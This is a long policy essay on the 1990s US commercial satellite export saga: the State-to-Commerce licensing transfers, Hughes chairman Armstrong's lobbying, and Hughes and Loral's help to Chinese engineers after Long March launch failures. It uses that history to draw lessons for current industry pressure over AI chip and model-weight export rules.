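# What the commercial satellite export saga teaches about industry pressure on AI security rules

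## Satellites, missiles and the two American licensing systems

In 1988 the United States began letting American companies ship commercial communications satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets. Several launches failed, and two satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, gave Chinese engineers technical help while investigating the failures. President Clinton had moved control over satellite exports from the State Department to the more trade-minded Commerce Department in 1996, and Congress responded to the episode by moving it back in 1998. People now cite the episode in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because American companies again want to sell China a product with military uses and are again pressing Washington over the terms.

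Analysts disagree about the lesson of the satellite controls. James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues in CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* that they took markets from American firms and built up foreign competitors, and he expects limits on AI chips to do the same. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, an issue brief from a Georgetown University research center, is less critical, concluding from the same history that controls can delay a rival without stopping it and that a delay is sometimes worth having. Congress made the 1998 change through the defense authorization act, the annual defense policy law that it almost always passes, and lawmakers now want to add chip export bills to this year's act. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for those bills, according to Political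 Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Bond and Lucas (2026) had reported in *Why the Nvidia scandal is a national security issue* that the Trump administration was under intense scrutiny over how America's top AI chips ended up in China.

An AI security rule is any binding or voluntary rule meant to prevent the theft, diversion or misuse of AI chips, model weights or dangerous capabilities. Such rules most often protect chips and weights. AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's H20, H200 or Blackwell, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some AI security rules are conventional export controls. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's briefing, describes Commerce Department guidance warning exporters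 that they may need a license for AI training chips if they know that the resulting model could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country. Buyers abroad can also rent computing power over the internet without importing anything, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes a bill that would bring some of that remote access under export control. A company's own promise to guard its weights is also an AI security rule, although it involves no license.

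### The rocket and the missile

A communications satellite is a civilian product, but the rocket that carries it into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. In China, the same state aerospace corporation built both. It included China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold launches to foreign customers, and the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which developed the rockets. The launch sites were on military bases.

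China's satellite launchers and missiles also shared hardware. According to *China*, the Congressional Research Service's long chronology of the satellite affair, the Long March 1 used the booster of the DF-4 missile, and the Long March 2, 3 and 4 families used that of the DF-5A, an intercontinental missile. China developed the missiles first, turned them into space launchers, and then modernized the two lines in parallel. American analysts had trouble counting China's intercontinental missiles, partly because a booster could be used for either a missile or a launcher.

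The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compared launch rockets and ballistic missiles across 11 categories of technology, in a chart that a Senate subcommittee made public. Six were the same in both:

- staging mechanisms
- propellants
- air frames, motor cases, liners and insulation
- engines or motors
- thrust vector controls, which steer by redirecting the exhaust
- exhaust nozzles

Four were similar: reentry vehicles, payload separation, inertial guidance and control, and strap-on boosters. Only the warhead was unique to missiles.

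A shared category means that rockets and missiles need the same kind of part, but advice that improves the part in one won't necessarily improve it in the other. The CIA said that the four similar categories, which included guidance, required case-by-case analysis. The most serious accusations against the satellite makers later concerned guidance.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the overlap mattered. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists stressed the differences between the Long March rocket and the DF-5A missile. The Long March was longer and bent more in flight, and it carried a bigger nose cone because satellites are bulkier than warheads, so it suffered stresses that the missile did not. Warheads also have to survive the heat of reentry, which satellites never face. Henry Sokolski, a Defense Department official under the first President Bush, thought all of the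 satellite exports had helped China "perfect its military rocketry." He was concerned less with parts than with what he called intangible technology: quality control, design checks, and analysis of the forces a rocket and its payload exert on each other during flight.

Pike was comparing machines and Sokolski was comparing skills, so both could be right. Experts at the Monterey Institute of International Studies took a middle position. They judged much of the technology and expertise "virtually interchangeable" but said that a country able to release several satellites from one rocket could not necessarily aim several warheads from one missile, which requires greater precision and motors that can stop and restart.

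Skills were also harder to guard than the satellites themselves. A satellite can travel to the launch site in a sealed container, but its makers have to talk to the rocket's makers, over months or years, about how to join the two. Defense and State Department officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that this joining technology particularly worried them, according to Schinasi's 1998 Senate testimony, *Export Controls*. Accelerometers, separation mechanisms, attitude controls and kick motors (the small engines that push a satellite into its final orbit) all have counterparts in missiles.

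The satellite itself raised a separate concern, whoever launched it. Earlier testimony, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), lists nine features that made a commercial satellite militarily sensitive, including resistance to jamming, encryption, hardening against radiation, and links that pass data between satellites without a ground station. An antenna that can focus on a spot about 200 nautical miles across or less can double as a listening device. These features could help an army communicate in wartime, though they would not help China build a missile.

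### Two lists, two departments

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item or technical knowledge to a foreign buyer or person. Two American departments issued them for goods with military applications. The State Department licensed military items on its Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licensed most dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses, from its Commerce Control List under the Export Administration Regulations. Until 1992 every satellite was on the Munitions List. The United States was the only country that treated communications satellites as munitions, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*.

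The two systems, as GAO found them in 1998, differed in these ways:

| | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| What officials weigh | National security and foreign policy, without regard to commercial interests | Trade and economic interests along with security and foreign policy |
| Who decides | State, usually with Defense alone | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; for sensitive satellites after 1996, by majority vote |
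| Which destinations need a license | All | Particular countries for particular reasons; all, for sensitive satellites after 1996 |
| Deadlines and reasons | Less predictable; officials can refuse by citing security or foreign policy | Clear time frames and fuller reasons for refusals |
| Notice to Congress | Above dollar thresholds, and for all satellites | Only for items under antiterrorism controls |
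| Monitors | From the Defense Department | From the Defense Department, but a requirement only after late 1996 |

The biggest practical difference was how much influence the Defense Department had. State and Defense officials told GAO that State routinely deferred when Defense raised a security concern. Under Commerce, Defense had to win over a majority of the five agencies or take its objection to a cabinet-level board, which no one had done in recent years. Commerce had added controls to bring its handling of sensitive satellites closer to State's, and GAO credited them with closing some of the gaps, but this one remained.

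Technical knowledge was another weak point. Helping a foreign person with a military item is a defense service, which needs a State Department license even if the company ships no hardware. The exporter of a satellite on the Munitions List therefore needed a technical assistance agreement that specified what its engineers could discuss, and Defense could examine the terms in advance. Under a Commerce license, the exporter had to go to State only if the talks went beyond the basic data for attaching the satellite to the rocket, which officials called "form, fit, and function." The company was often the first to know when its talks had gone beyond that data.

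Defense Department monitors, who attend technical meetings and launches to stop unlicensed disclosure, could have been a second check. But until late 1996, only State Department licenses required them. Defense officials later told Congress that three Hughes-built satellites that did not need a State license were launched from China in 1995 and 1996 without monitoring.

According to the GAO testimony, neither State nor Commerce had ever refused a license for a satellite launch, which makes the choice of department look less decisive. Under both, security depended on the conditions attached to each license: what the engineers could say, who listened, and who reviewed the documents before they left the country.

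Lawmakers now want to copy the State Department's system of notifying Congress for AI chip exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department must tell Congress before it licenses major defense equipment worth $14 million or more, or other defense articles and services worth $50 million or more. For exports to China, it must then wait at least 30 days, during which Congress can forbid the export by joint resolution. The Commerce Department, which licenses AI chips, has no equivalent duty. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would create one. The draft covered sales to adversaries of any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, compares it to the review that Congress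 has applied to arms sales since 1976. A joint resolution needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so the bill would more surely give Congress time and information than the power to block a sale on its own. The version now heading for the defense act would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

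### The opening to China and its conditions

American satellite makers turned to foreign rockets because demand for launches was outgrowing domestic capacity. China's launch prices were low enough that Washington worried about its own launch companies. In January 1989 China agreed to charge prices "on a par" with those of Western competitors, and the United States agreed to let it launch nine American-built satellites through 1994. A second agreement, in March 1995, allowed up to 11 more launches to geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, at prices no more than 15 percent below Western ones. Two years later the US Trade Representative reported that China had broken the pricing terms on a launch for a Philippine customer. China also bought American satellites, and Loral's 1997 contract to sell it one, Chinasat-8, was worth $200 million.

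On September 9, 1988, the Reagan administration notified Congress that it would approve the first licenses, for one Asiasat satellite and two Australian Aussat satellites, subject to conditions. The main condition was a safeguards agreement, which the United States and China signed that December and replaced in February 1993 after renegotiating the security procedures. The agreement allowed American officials to work as monitors in China. Each exporter also wrote a technology transfer control plan, which the Defense Department had to approve, explaining how it would keep its staff from disclosing more than the license allowed. These plans typically required monitors at technical meetings and a Defense Department review of any data before release. The safeguards were detailed, but the companies carried out much of the daily work, and their engineers had a strong commercial reason to want the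 next launch to succeed.

After the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions. In February 1990 Congress wrote them into law, suspending exports to China of Munitions List items and of satellites for Chinese launch. The law let a president lift the suspension by reporting that doing so was in the national interest. Bush had already allowed the export of the first three satellites in December 1989, and China launched the first of them, Asiasat, on April 7, 1990.

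These presidential waivers became the normal route. The Congressional Research Service counts 13 between 1989 and 1998, covering 20 satellite projects. Bush issued three, for nine projects, and Clinton issued ten, for eleven. Seven of the 13 were issued in 1996. China was the listed end user for only one of the 12 projects approved before 1996, but for five of the eight approved from 1996 on. The policy had started by allowing China to launch satellites for other customers, and it was increasingly being used to allow satellite sales to China itself.

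Presidents sometimes used the case-by-case procedure to refuse exports. On April 30, 1991, Bush cleared the Australian satellites and a Swedish one but refused American parts for a Chinese satellite, the Dongfanghong-3, citing "serious proliferation concerns." The refusal lasted until September 1992, when a new waiver allowed the parts.

The Tiananmen suspension applied to satellites on both the State Department and Commerce Department lists. But when the United States penalized China in 1993 for sending missile equipment to Pakistan, the sanctions blocked exports of satellites under State Department control and not those under Commerce Department control. The choice of list could now decide whether a company had a customer for its satellite.

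## How satellite makers won looser licensing, 1992 to 1996

In October 1992 the first Bush administration moved about half of commercial communications satellites from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and in October 1996 the Clinton administration moved the rest. Hughes lobbied hard for the second transfer, which an expert committee advised against and the secretary of state at first refused.

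### The first transfer

In November 1990 Bush ordered officials to take dual-use items off the Munitions List unless doing so would jeopardize significant national security interests. He wanted American controls to match the industrial list of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist countries. The industrial list included communications satellites, so the allies already treated them as dual-use goods.

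The State Department led the review that followed, from December 1990 to April 1992. Commerce wanted control of all satellites except strictly military ones. State and Defense wanted to decide item by item, and they prevailed. A working group set a performance threshold for each of the nine militarily sensitive features. State kept every satellite that reached any of the thresholds, along with the sensitive components and the technology for designing and building satellites. Commerce got the other satellites, about half of the total, as Schinasi reported in GAO's 1997 review of the transfers.

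During the review, industry groups had asked the government to move all commercial communications satellites, ground stations and related technical data to Commerce licensing. Commerce officials were also dissatisfied with the limited transfer, noting that it only partly fulfilled Bush's order. So before Clinton took office, the satellite makers had an ally inside the government that wanted the rest transferred.

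### The missile sanctions of August 1993

In late August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. The US Arms Export Control Act and Export Administration Act required penalties for certain trade in goods on the list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Category I of the regime's list covers missile systems and their major subsystems, and category II covers components, materials and test equipment. Senator Fred Thompson, the Republican chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, later complained that the administration had chosen the milder category II sanctions because it could prove only that China had shipped missile canisters, not that there were missiles inside.

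For a category II offense, American law required the State and Commerce departments to refuse exports of the listed missile parts. It also allowed them to refuse other goods that contained listed parts, including satellites. According to Schinasi, the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, left that choice to the two departments, and they chose differently. Because the law had not forced State to stop satellite exports, the manufacturers' objections shifted from the sanctions to State's control over satellites.

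State Department spokesman Mike McCurry said the two-year sanctions would mainly affect satellite sales, possibly worth $400 million to $500 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flourishing U.S. Satellite Business May Be Grounded by Curbs on China*. Hughes was likely to be among the first companies hurt, because over the previous two years it had built a several-hundred-million-dollar business selling satellites to China and launching them there.

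C. Michael Armstrong, who had become chairman of Hughes in 1992, listed the damage for a Senate subcommittee in July 1998 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *An Industry View of the Satellite Export Licensing Process*, 1999). Customers in Australia and Hong Kong who had chosen Chinese rockets could not launch. China canceled an order for two satellites for its banking system, worth about $100 million, and gave it to DASA, a German manufacturer. DASA also got the work covered by a canceled memorandum of understanding, which Armstrong thought could have led to more than $1 billion of business for Hughes. Armstrong spoke of "billions of dollars lost," but the losses he itemized came to about $100 million in firm orders and a much larger sum in orders that China had not yet placed.

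China pledged in October 1994 to abide by the regime's guidelines, and the administration waived the sanctions that year, before the full two years were up. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials argued that access to satellite launches had been a key incentive in getting China to control its missile exports. Thompson disagreed, telling the 1998 hearing that China had broken its promise after the sanctions ended.

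### Armstrong's campaign

Armstrong testified that from August 1993 to 1996 he worked to convince "many in Washington" to move satellite licensing to the Commerce Department. He began with letters, and senators quoted from four of them at the hearing.

On September 7, 1993, he wrote to Clinton: "I have a problem at Hughes, and would appreciate your help." He said the sanctions could cost thousands of California jobs, and that Hughes satellites would carry CNN and the BBC to Chinese viewers and contribute nothing to nuclear proliferation. On October 21 he wrote to Secretary of State Warren Christopher that two senior Chinese officials had told him China would recommit to the missile regime if the United States dropped the sanctions. He suggested that Clinton could then make a positive foreign policy announcement and put a difficult jobs issue behind him. On October 29 he asked the president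 to resolve the matter at a summit of Pacific leaders in Seattle that November, and reminded him of past support: "You asked me to support your changes in export policies, I did." On November 16 he told Sandy Berger at the White House and Leon Fuerth, the vice president's security adviser, that both governments agreed in substance and only had to settle who would take the first step.

Thompson asked whether Armstrong had acted as a go-between for the two governments. Armstrong answered that the State Department had asked him to discuss "one or two points" with the Chinese, and that American officials had briefed him before his trips and debriefed him afterwards. So while he was lobbying to end the sanctions, with a large financial interest in the result, he was also carrying messages in the talks about ending them at the government's request. Thompson did not object to companies arguing for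 their interests, but he said that American corporations should not serve as "mini-state departments."

On December 4, 1993, Clinton came to Los Angeles for a televised discussion of Southern California's economy. Defense cuts had forced Hughes to lay off tens of thousands of people, and the city was still recovering from the 1992 riots. Armstrong described how the sanctions were hurting his workers, and Clinton agreed to look into it.

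Armstrong then took the case to Washington. By his account, he met the secretaries of defense, commerce and the treasury, the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency, the national security adviser, the trade representative, an under secretary of state, and members of Congress from both parties, including Newt Gingrich, John McCain, Sam Nunn and Dianne Feinstein. He asked each of them whether they agreed that a commercial communications satellite was a commercial product and not a security risk, and whether they would support moving it to Commerce if the issue reached them. He testified that nobody expressed disagreement after discussing it with him, and he left believing he had their support.

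Armstrong's first question was about the satellite, which Hughes shipped to China in a locked crate under constant guard and camera surveillance. It left out the engineers' talks about joining the satellite to the rocket, which worried the Defense Department more. Senator Arlen Specter made the same point at the hearing, telling Armstrong that he had addressed only "one aspect" of the problem. An official could agree that the satellite was harmless and still want the State Department to control the engineers' talks.

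Many members of Congress were already on the industry's side. On September 20, 1993, Gingrich, then the House minority whip, wrote to Clinton with the Democratic majority leader, Richard Gephardt, and two leaders of the House trade subcommittee. They called for "dramatic reform in U.S. export control policy" and recommended lifting controls on all telecommunications equipment for civilian users. Thirty members of the California delegation, from both parties, asked Christopher to exclude commercial satellites from any list of goods subject to sanctions.

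Executives also held formal advisory posts. In 1994 Armstrong became chairman of the President's Export Council, which advised the president on expanding exports and had nearly 50 members from business, agriculture, labor, Congress and the executive branch. Its subcommittee on export controls, led by Michael Jordan of Westinghouse, prepared a report on unilateral sanctions and considered which department should license what. Armstrong also sat on an advisory council to Christopher and persuaded him to review how the government applied sanctions. According to Schinasi, the Export Council's chairman met the secretary of state in April 1995 to discuss satellite licensing and how the sanctions affected launches from China.

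The documents on the satellite campaign mostly concern one company and its chairman, and trade associations appear less often. GAO says industry groups supported a full transfer in the early 1990s but doesn't name them. When its auditors studied the second transfer, they interviewed the Aerospace Industries Association, which represented makers of engines and spacecraft, as well as Hughes, Lockheed Martin and other manufacturers.

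### The case for Commerce licensing

Satellite makers complained partly about delay and unpredictability. They preferred Commerce's deadlines and fuller explanations, and they told GAO that notifying Congress of each satellite sale could cause delay. Steven Dorfman, Hughes's vice chairman, told senators that foreign customers insisted Hughes be responsible for obtaining every American license. If it failed, it would be in default and would have to refund all the money. He said Hughes objected each time that this was unreasonable but always accepted it, because customers did not trust Washington to issue the licenses.

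Commerce was not always prompt either. On October 8, 1997, a year after the second transfer, Hughes wrote to ask whether certain satellites and components needed a license. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, said Commerce had still not replied almost ten months later. Dorfman had not seen the letter before, though his advisers told him there was an explanation.

Foreign competition was a stronger argument because the German orders supported it. Dorfman said China's simple answer to American sanctions was to buy European satellites, which he considered nearly as good. Two European groups, Matra with DASA and Aerospatiale with Alcatel, were competing with Hughes and had strong support from their governments. Armstrong could not see why Washington punished China by blocking American exports instead of Chinese ones.

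Thompson replied that sanctions almost always hurt an industry that had nothing to do with the offense, and that "if you wait for a direct relationship, you never will have sanctions." He was addressing whether Washington should be able to use trade as a penalty at all, while Dorfman was addressing whether a penalty works when only one supplier country imposes it. The German orders are good evidence for Dorfman's argument, but China made its October 1994 pledge while the sanctions were in force, which suggests that they may have had some effect.

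The end of the Cold War strengthened the industry's case. Dorfman said that about three-quarters of Hughes's space business had come from the government in the mid-1980s, and that by 1998 the proportions had almost reversed. He argued that commercial sales now helped sustain the company's military satellite work, so losing them would weaken a supplier the Pentagon needed. In *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, a University of Maryland study, Lamb (2005) found that the evidence on balance favored the manufacturers and other advocates of freer trade, partly because national security depends on a strong domestic industry. That judgment rests in part on what happened after Congress tightened the rules again.

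Commerce also argued on legal grounds that satellites for commercial use were by definition not munitions, and that America's allies did not treat them as munitions. State and Defense answered that an item belonged on the Munitions List because of its sensitivity and military design, regardless of the buyer's intended use. They were particularly worried about antijamming equipment, links between satellites and on-board signal processing. Manufacturers countered that some of the nine features were no longer unique to military satellites. Both sides could be right about the same feature, since a technology that has spread to commercial products can still be useful to an army.

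### Christopher's choice and the president's

The Clinton administration had leaned early on toward moving satellite licensing to the Commerce Department. In September 1993 the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee, which included most government agencies, promised to review dual-use items on the Munitions List, such as communications satellites, to speed their transfer.

In April 1995, the month the Export Council's chairman met Christopher, State set up a technical working group with members from Defense, Commerce, the National Security Agency, NASA and the intelligence community. The group had to decide whether officials could define the nine sensitive features more narrowly without harming security. In October 1995 it recommended that State adjust the definitions and keep control of the satellites that still met them.

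That month Christopher chose to follow the working group rather than give up State's authority over commercial satellites entirely. According to Schinasi, the decision was also consistent with advice industry had given through the Defense Trade Advisory Group. Industry's formal advice to State therefore seems to have been more modest than the full transfer Armstrong was seeking.

Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the president. While the appeal was pending, Clinton signed an executive order in December 1995 that opened Commerce's license applications to review by State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. GAO had criticized the lack of such review in several earlier reports. In March 1996, after more meetings among the agencies, Clinton announced that licensing of all commercial communications satellites would move to Commerce.

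When the decision became a scandal two years later, Christopher described his role in *Satellite Exports*, an article for the *Los Angeles Times*. He confirmed that he had first chosen to keep the more advanced satellites under State's control. He wrote that by the end of the review he was satisfied that State would still play a significant role and could raise security concerns "to the highest level." He had relied on the advice of Lynn Davis, his under secretary for arms control, and of senior Defense officials. He also wrote that "No one was overruled" and that Clinton had acted with the agreement of all the interested parties.

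Critics gave a different account. Thompson pointed out that officials under both Bush and Clinton had studied the question and twice concluded that the sensitive satellites should stay with State. Clinton had instead followed the advice of his commerce secretary, Ron Brown, Thompson said in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Adequacy of Commerce Department Satellite Export Controls* (1999), the record of two earlier hearings. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, wrote in a July 1998 article that Clinton had acted against the "express counsel" of his secretaries of state and defense and his director of central intelligence.

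Armstrong disputed Baker's version. He had understood from William Perry, the defense secretary, and James Woolsey, the CIA director, that they very much supported the transfer, though he added that he had no inside knowledge of the final discussion. Woolsey had left the CIA in January 1995, so his view could not have settled the matter.

GAO's account is the most useful on this point because its auditors worked in 1996, before the scandal. Commerce told them that Clinton had acted on the unanimous recommendation of Defense, Commerce and State, and that GAO had relied on the views of junior staff. Schinasi replied that the auditors had interviewed senior officials, including the heads of the Defense and State offices that handled export licensing. She wrote that the agencies became unanimous only after Commerce appealed and the president decided. But the same report also described the agencies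 as developing "a common recommendation to the President," which implies that they agreed before he decided.

It is therefore unclear whether Christopher changed his mind shortly before Clinton's decision or only accepted it afterwards, though his own article suggests the former. The rest of the sequence is undisputed. Christopher approved the expert working group's recommendation, Commerce appealed, and Clinton did what Commerce wanted. If Christopher had already changed his mind, nobody had to overrule him, but the recommendation was still rejected.

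### What changed on October 21, 1996

The transfer took effect on October 21, 1996, according to the Commerce Department's official rule, *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1996). The Department of Commerce (1997) repeated that date when it amended the rule a year later. The State Department published a matching change to its own list, which it later dated to October 26 (State Department, 1998) and GAO dated to November.

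Commerce now licensed every commercial communications satellite, including those with any of the nine sensitive features. It took over licensing of kick motors shipped for a particular satellite launch, provided the motors had no military design and could not restart in orbit. It also licensed the data that a satellite maker had to give the launch company, such as the satellite's mass, planned orbit, and electrical and mechanical connections.

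The State Department kept control of rockets and of detailed design and manufacturing data for all spacecraft. It also still licensed technical help that went beyond the basic connection data, so on paper the administration had not loosened control over the help that most worried the Defense Department.

Nine days before the rule took effect, Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-50* (1996). He wrote that exporting these satellites had "serious potential to harm U.S. national security," and he ordered Commerce to keep controlling them even where foreign companies sold comparable products. Ordinarily, proof that a product was available abroad could force Commerce to lift controls imposed only for national security. Clinton had accepted the industry's view of which department should issue the licenses, but not Armstrong's view that a satellite was as harmless as a telephone wire.

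Commerce now required a license for every destination except Canada, and the five agencies voted where a Commerce official would normally have decided. GAO described three more safeguards:

- Exporters could not use bulk licenses that covered many shipments.
- A foreign product that contained an American satellite needed American permission for re-export, however small the American share of its value.
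- An existing contract did not protect an exporter from new controls.

Administration officials told GAO that they meant to change the licensing procedure, not the policy on which exports to allow. GAO was not convinced that the policy would stay the same, because Commerce had a legal duty to weigh trade. It also found that the new safeguards did not apply to the satellites that had moved to Commerce in 1992. Commerce did not require a license to market a satellite abroad, and it told one large manufacturer that some of its technical data did not need an individual license. Unlike State, Commerce did not make exporters pay the travel costs of the Defense Department's monitors.

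Manufacturers had won protection from the kind of sanctions that had hurt them in 1993. State returned four pending satellite applications, two of them for launches in China. Exporters could take most of those requests to Commerce instead, where licenses were free of some sanctions and did not require notifying Congress. Senator Susan Collins objected that a country that spread missile technology could still buy American satellites if it had "the foresight to export their technology in merely component form."

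Under the new system, Commerce approved 22 licenses in fiscal year 1997, covering 71 commercial communications satellites worth $3.95 billion, according to the Bureau of Export Administration. Those figures do not show that the transfer caused the sales, since GAO found that State had never refused a license for a satellite launch either.

### How much the lobbying mattered

The hearing record shows that Armstrong had exceptional access, asked for a specific change and eventually got it. It also supports the narrower claim that he helped get the question considered. He asked Christopher to review the sanctions process, and Christopher agreed. The working group on satellites began in the same month that Armstrong, as Export Council chairman, met with Christopher, though no document shows that the meeting led to the group. The group did not recommend what Armstrong wanted.

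The decisive step was Commerce's appeal to the president, and the documents contain little about Hughes at that stage. Commerce had wanted control of all the satellites since the Bush administration, before Armstrong took up the issue, for its own reasons, including the allies' practice and its interest in a larger role. Lamb describes a long contest for control between the two departments, during which the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations all loosened the rules to keep American companies competitive. Gingrich and Gephardt had asked for much the same thing in September 1993. Clinton might have made the same decision without Armstrong, and the hearing produced no memorandum or testimony explaining what persuaded him.

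Senator Pete Domenici read aloud the "You asked me" passages from Armstrong's letter of October 29, 1993, and noted that Armstrong had later become chairman of the president's Export Council. Domenici said he was accusing no one, but he worried about "undue influence" from powerful executives on advisory bodies. Armstrong replied that his letter had been about policy, not politics. He also testified that he had first met Clinton at the Los Angeles discussion, five weeks after writing the letter. Yet in the letter he had recalled several requests from the president. The requests may have reached him through other people, but the hearing did not settle the point.

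Campaign money is weak evidence in Hughes's case. Armstrong remembered giving $1,000 to Bush in 1991 and $1,000 to Clinton in 1995, and said the company's political action committee had split its contributions about equally between the parties. The more serious allegations concerned the much larger donations of Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz.

Thompson was less interested in favors than in whether officials had heard both sides. Industry was getting its views heard, he said, "but where is the input coming from the other side?" Armstrong had told the senators that the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, did not disagree with him, and that the resistance came from a divided State Department. Yet GAO based its account of Defense's objections on senior officials who included the head of the department's technology security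 office. Armstrong had spoken to the secretary of defense and found support, but specialists lower in the department still worried about what American engineers might tell the Chinese.

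## What Hughes and Loral told Chinese rocket engineers

Before the Commerce Department took over all satellite licensing in October 1996, American engineers had already helped China investigate three failed launches. The failures destroyed two Hughes satellites, Optus B2 in December 1992 and Apstar-2 in January 1995, and a Loral satellite, Intelsat 708, in February 1996. After each failure, the engineers gave the rocket's builders advice that required a State Department license, which neither company had obtained.

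### How a failure becomes a transfer

A launch failure review is an engineering inquiry into why a rocket failed. Insurers have the most direct reason to want one, because they have just paid for one satellite and another customer wants them to cover the next. They also did not trust China's state-owned launch company to investigate itself. Intelsat 708, which was lost in a launch crash, carried $204.7 million of insurance, according to *The Role of Commercial Space Insurance in Technology Transfer to the PRC*, a chapter of the 1999 report by a House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox. After that crash, Paul O'Connor, a vice president at the insurance broker J&H Marsh & McLennan, said insurers had paid almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures.

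The satellite maker usually has more launches booked on the same family of rockets, and it can't launch them without insurance. It also has to show that its satellite did not cause the explosion, which it can do best by explaining what went wrong with the rocket. Its engineers then have to convince the rocket's builders of this explanation, because the builders might otherwise change nothing.

By that stage the engineers are helping a foreign company with an item on the Munitions List, which is a defense service even if they reveal no secrets. State Department officials gave the example of an encyclopedia article. Anyone may give it to a foreigner, but an experienced engineer who brings it into a technical discussion may need a license, because the engineer's judgment about what matters is itself help. The Air Force warned monitors in its 1997 handbook that the risk of a transfer was highest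 after an accident, because both sides want explanations and ask technical questions.

### Optus B2 and the nose cone

Hughes built Optus B2 for Australia's national satellite company, under a State Department license. On December 21, 1992, a Long March 2E rocket carrying the satellite exploded about 48 seconds after liftoff. The rocket was then close to the speed of sound, where unstable airflow shakes it violently.

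The satellite sat inside the fairing, the nose cone that protects a rocket's cargo during the climb through the atmosphere. The Long March 2E's fairing was wider than the rocket beneath it, a shape that is shaken especially hard in flight. The fairing also had to split in two to release the satellite, so the rivets along its seam had to be strong enough to hold during the climb but weak enough to give way when it was time to open.

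In January 1993 Al Wittmann, Hughes's chief technologist, became sure that the fairing had collapsed and crushed the satellite. By his account, 70 to 80 percent of Hughes's investigators agreed that the company should not use the rocket again until China improved the fairing. But Hughes's license barred the company from helping China improve its rockets without separate approval. That April Donald Majors, who handled international affairs in Hughes's Washington office, informally asked the State Department for its view. He told his colleagues that State would almost certainly refuse a license if there was the slightest chance of helping Chinese missiles. He also proposed an "advance softening up process," with briefings for friends and adversaries in the government. Ten days later, Hughes managers discussed a slide that called a license unlikely, and the company never applied for one.

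China's engineers would not accept blame either, since a faulty rocket would be hard to insure. On May 12, 1993, the two sides signed minutes recording that neither the rocket nor the satellite had a flaw that caused the failure. John Perkins, who negotiated launch contracts for Hughes, later told House investigators the document meant that Hughes would not blame the fairing in writing and that China was to "go fix the fairing."

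Hughes also told the Chinese how to fix the fairing. Wittmann wrote a paper on its weaknesses, and the leaders of the investigation cut it down to a few slides because the full paper seemed too detailed to submit for government approval. The slides recommended a bracket or block to stop the two halves from overlapping, and stronger rivets along the seam. A fax sheet dated June 25, 1993, approving the slides' release bears the signature of Lieutenant Colonel Allen Coates, a Defense Department monitor. Coates later said that he did not remember approving them and doubted that he would have. Even if he did approve them, a monitor had no authority to widen a State Department license.

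When Hughes and Chinese officials briefed the insurers in London that September, Hughes left out its concerns about the fairing, though the head of its investigation thought American underwriters may have heard about them separately. Hughes's representative in Beijing had argued that blaming the rocket would raise the cost of insurance and damage the company's business in China for years.

China increased the number of screws holding the nose cap from 21 to 41 and added others along the seam's cover strip. Steven Burke, a Hughes structural engineer, called these "token changes" that would not prevent another failure. Wittmann judged them good enough for the replacement satellite, Optus B3, which reached orbit in August 1994. The fairing failed again five months later, so whatever Hughes had told China by then had not taught it to build a sound one.

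### Apstar-2 and the Commerce Department's approval

On January 26, 1995, another Long March 2E exploded about 50 seconds into its flight. It was carrying the Apstar-2 satellite for a Chinese-controlled company in Hong Kong. Chinese officials reported that debris killed six villagers. Hughes had put extra instruments on its satellites after the first failure, and the readings again pointed to the fairing. Its engineers also noticed that both failures had happened in strong winter winds, while the rocket's three successful launches had not.

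The Commerce Department had licensed Apstar-2, so the rules did not require a monitor, and none attended the investigation. Hughes's engineers now went well beyond rivets. Much of the new work concerned coupled loads analysis, which calculates the stresses on a rocket and its satellite as a single structure. The two bend and vibrate together in flight, so neither builder can work out the forces alone. Engineers model each mathematically as a grid of connected points, then join the models to compute how the whole stack will respond to engine vibration and wind. If the models are too crude, engineers will underestimate the forces and may make a part too weak.

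Hughes sent a team to Beijing to work on the method with Chinese engineers. The Defense Department reviewed Hughes's reports in December 1998 and concluded that the company had given China "sufficient know-how to correct the overall deficiencies" in its oversimplified models, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also found that Hughes had pointed out serious flaws in China's calculation of the air pressure on the fairing. After working with Hughes, China strengthened the fairing, improved its coupled loads analysis, set stricter wind limits for launches and adjusted the rocket's steering to reduce the strain from wind. The Long March 2E flew successfully in November and December 1995.

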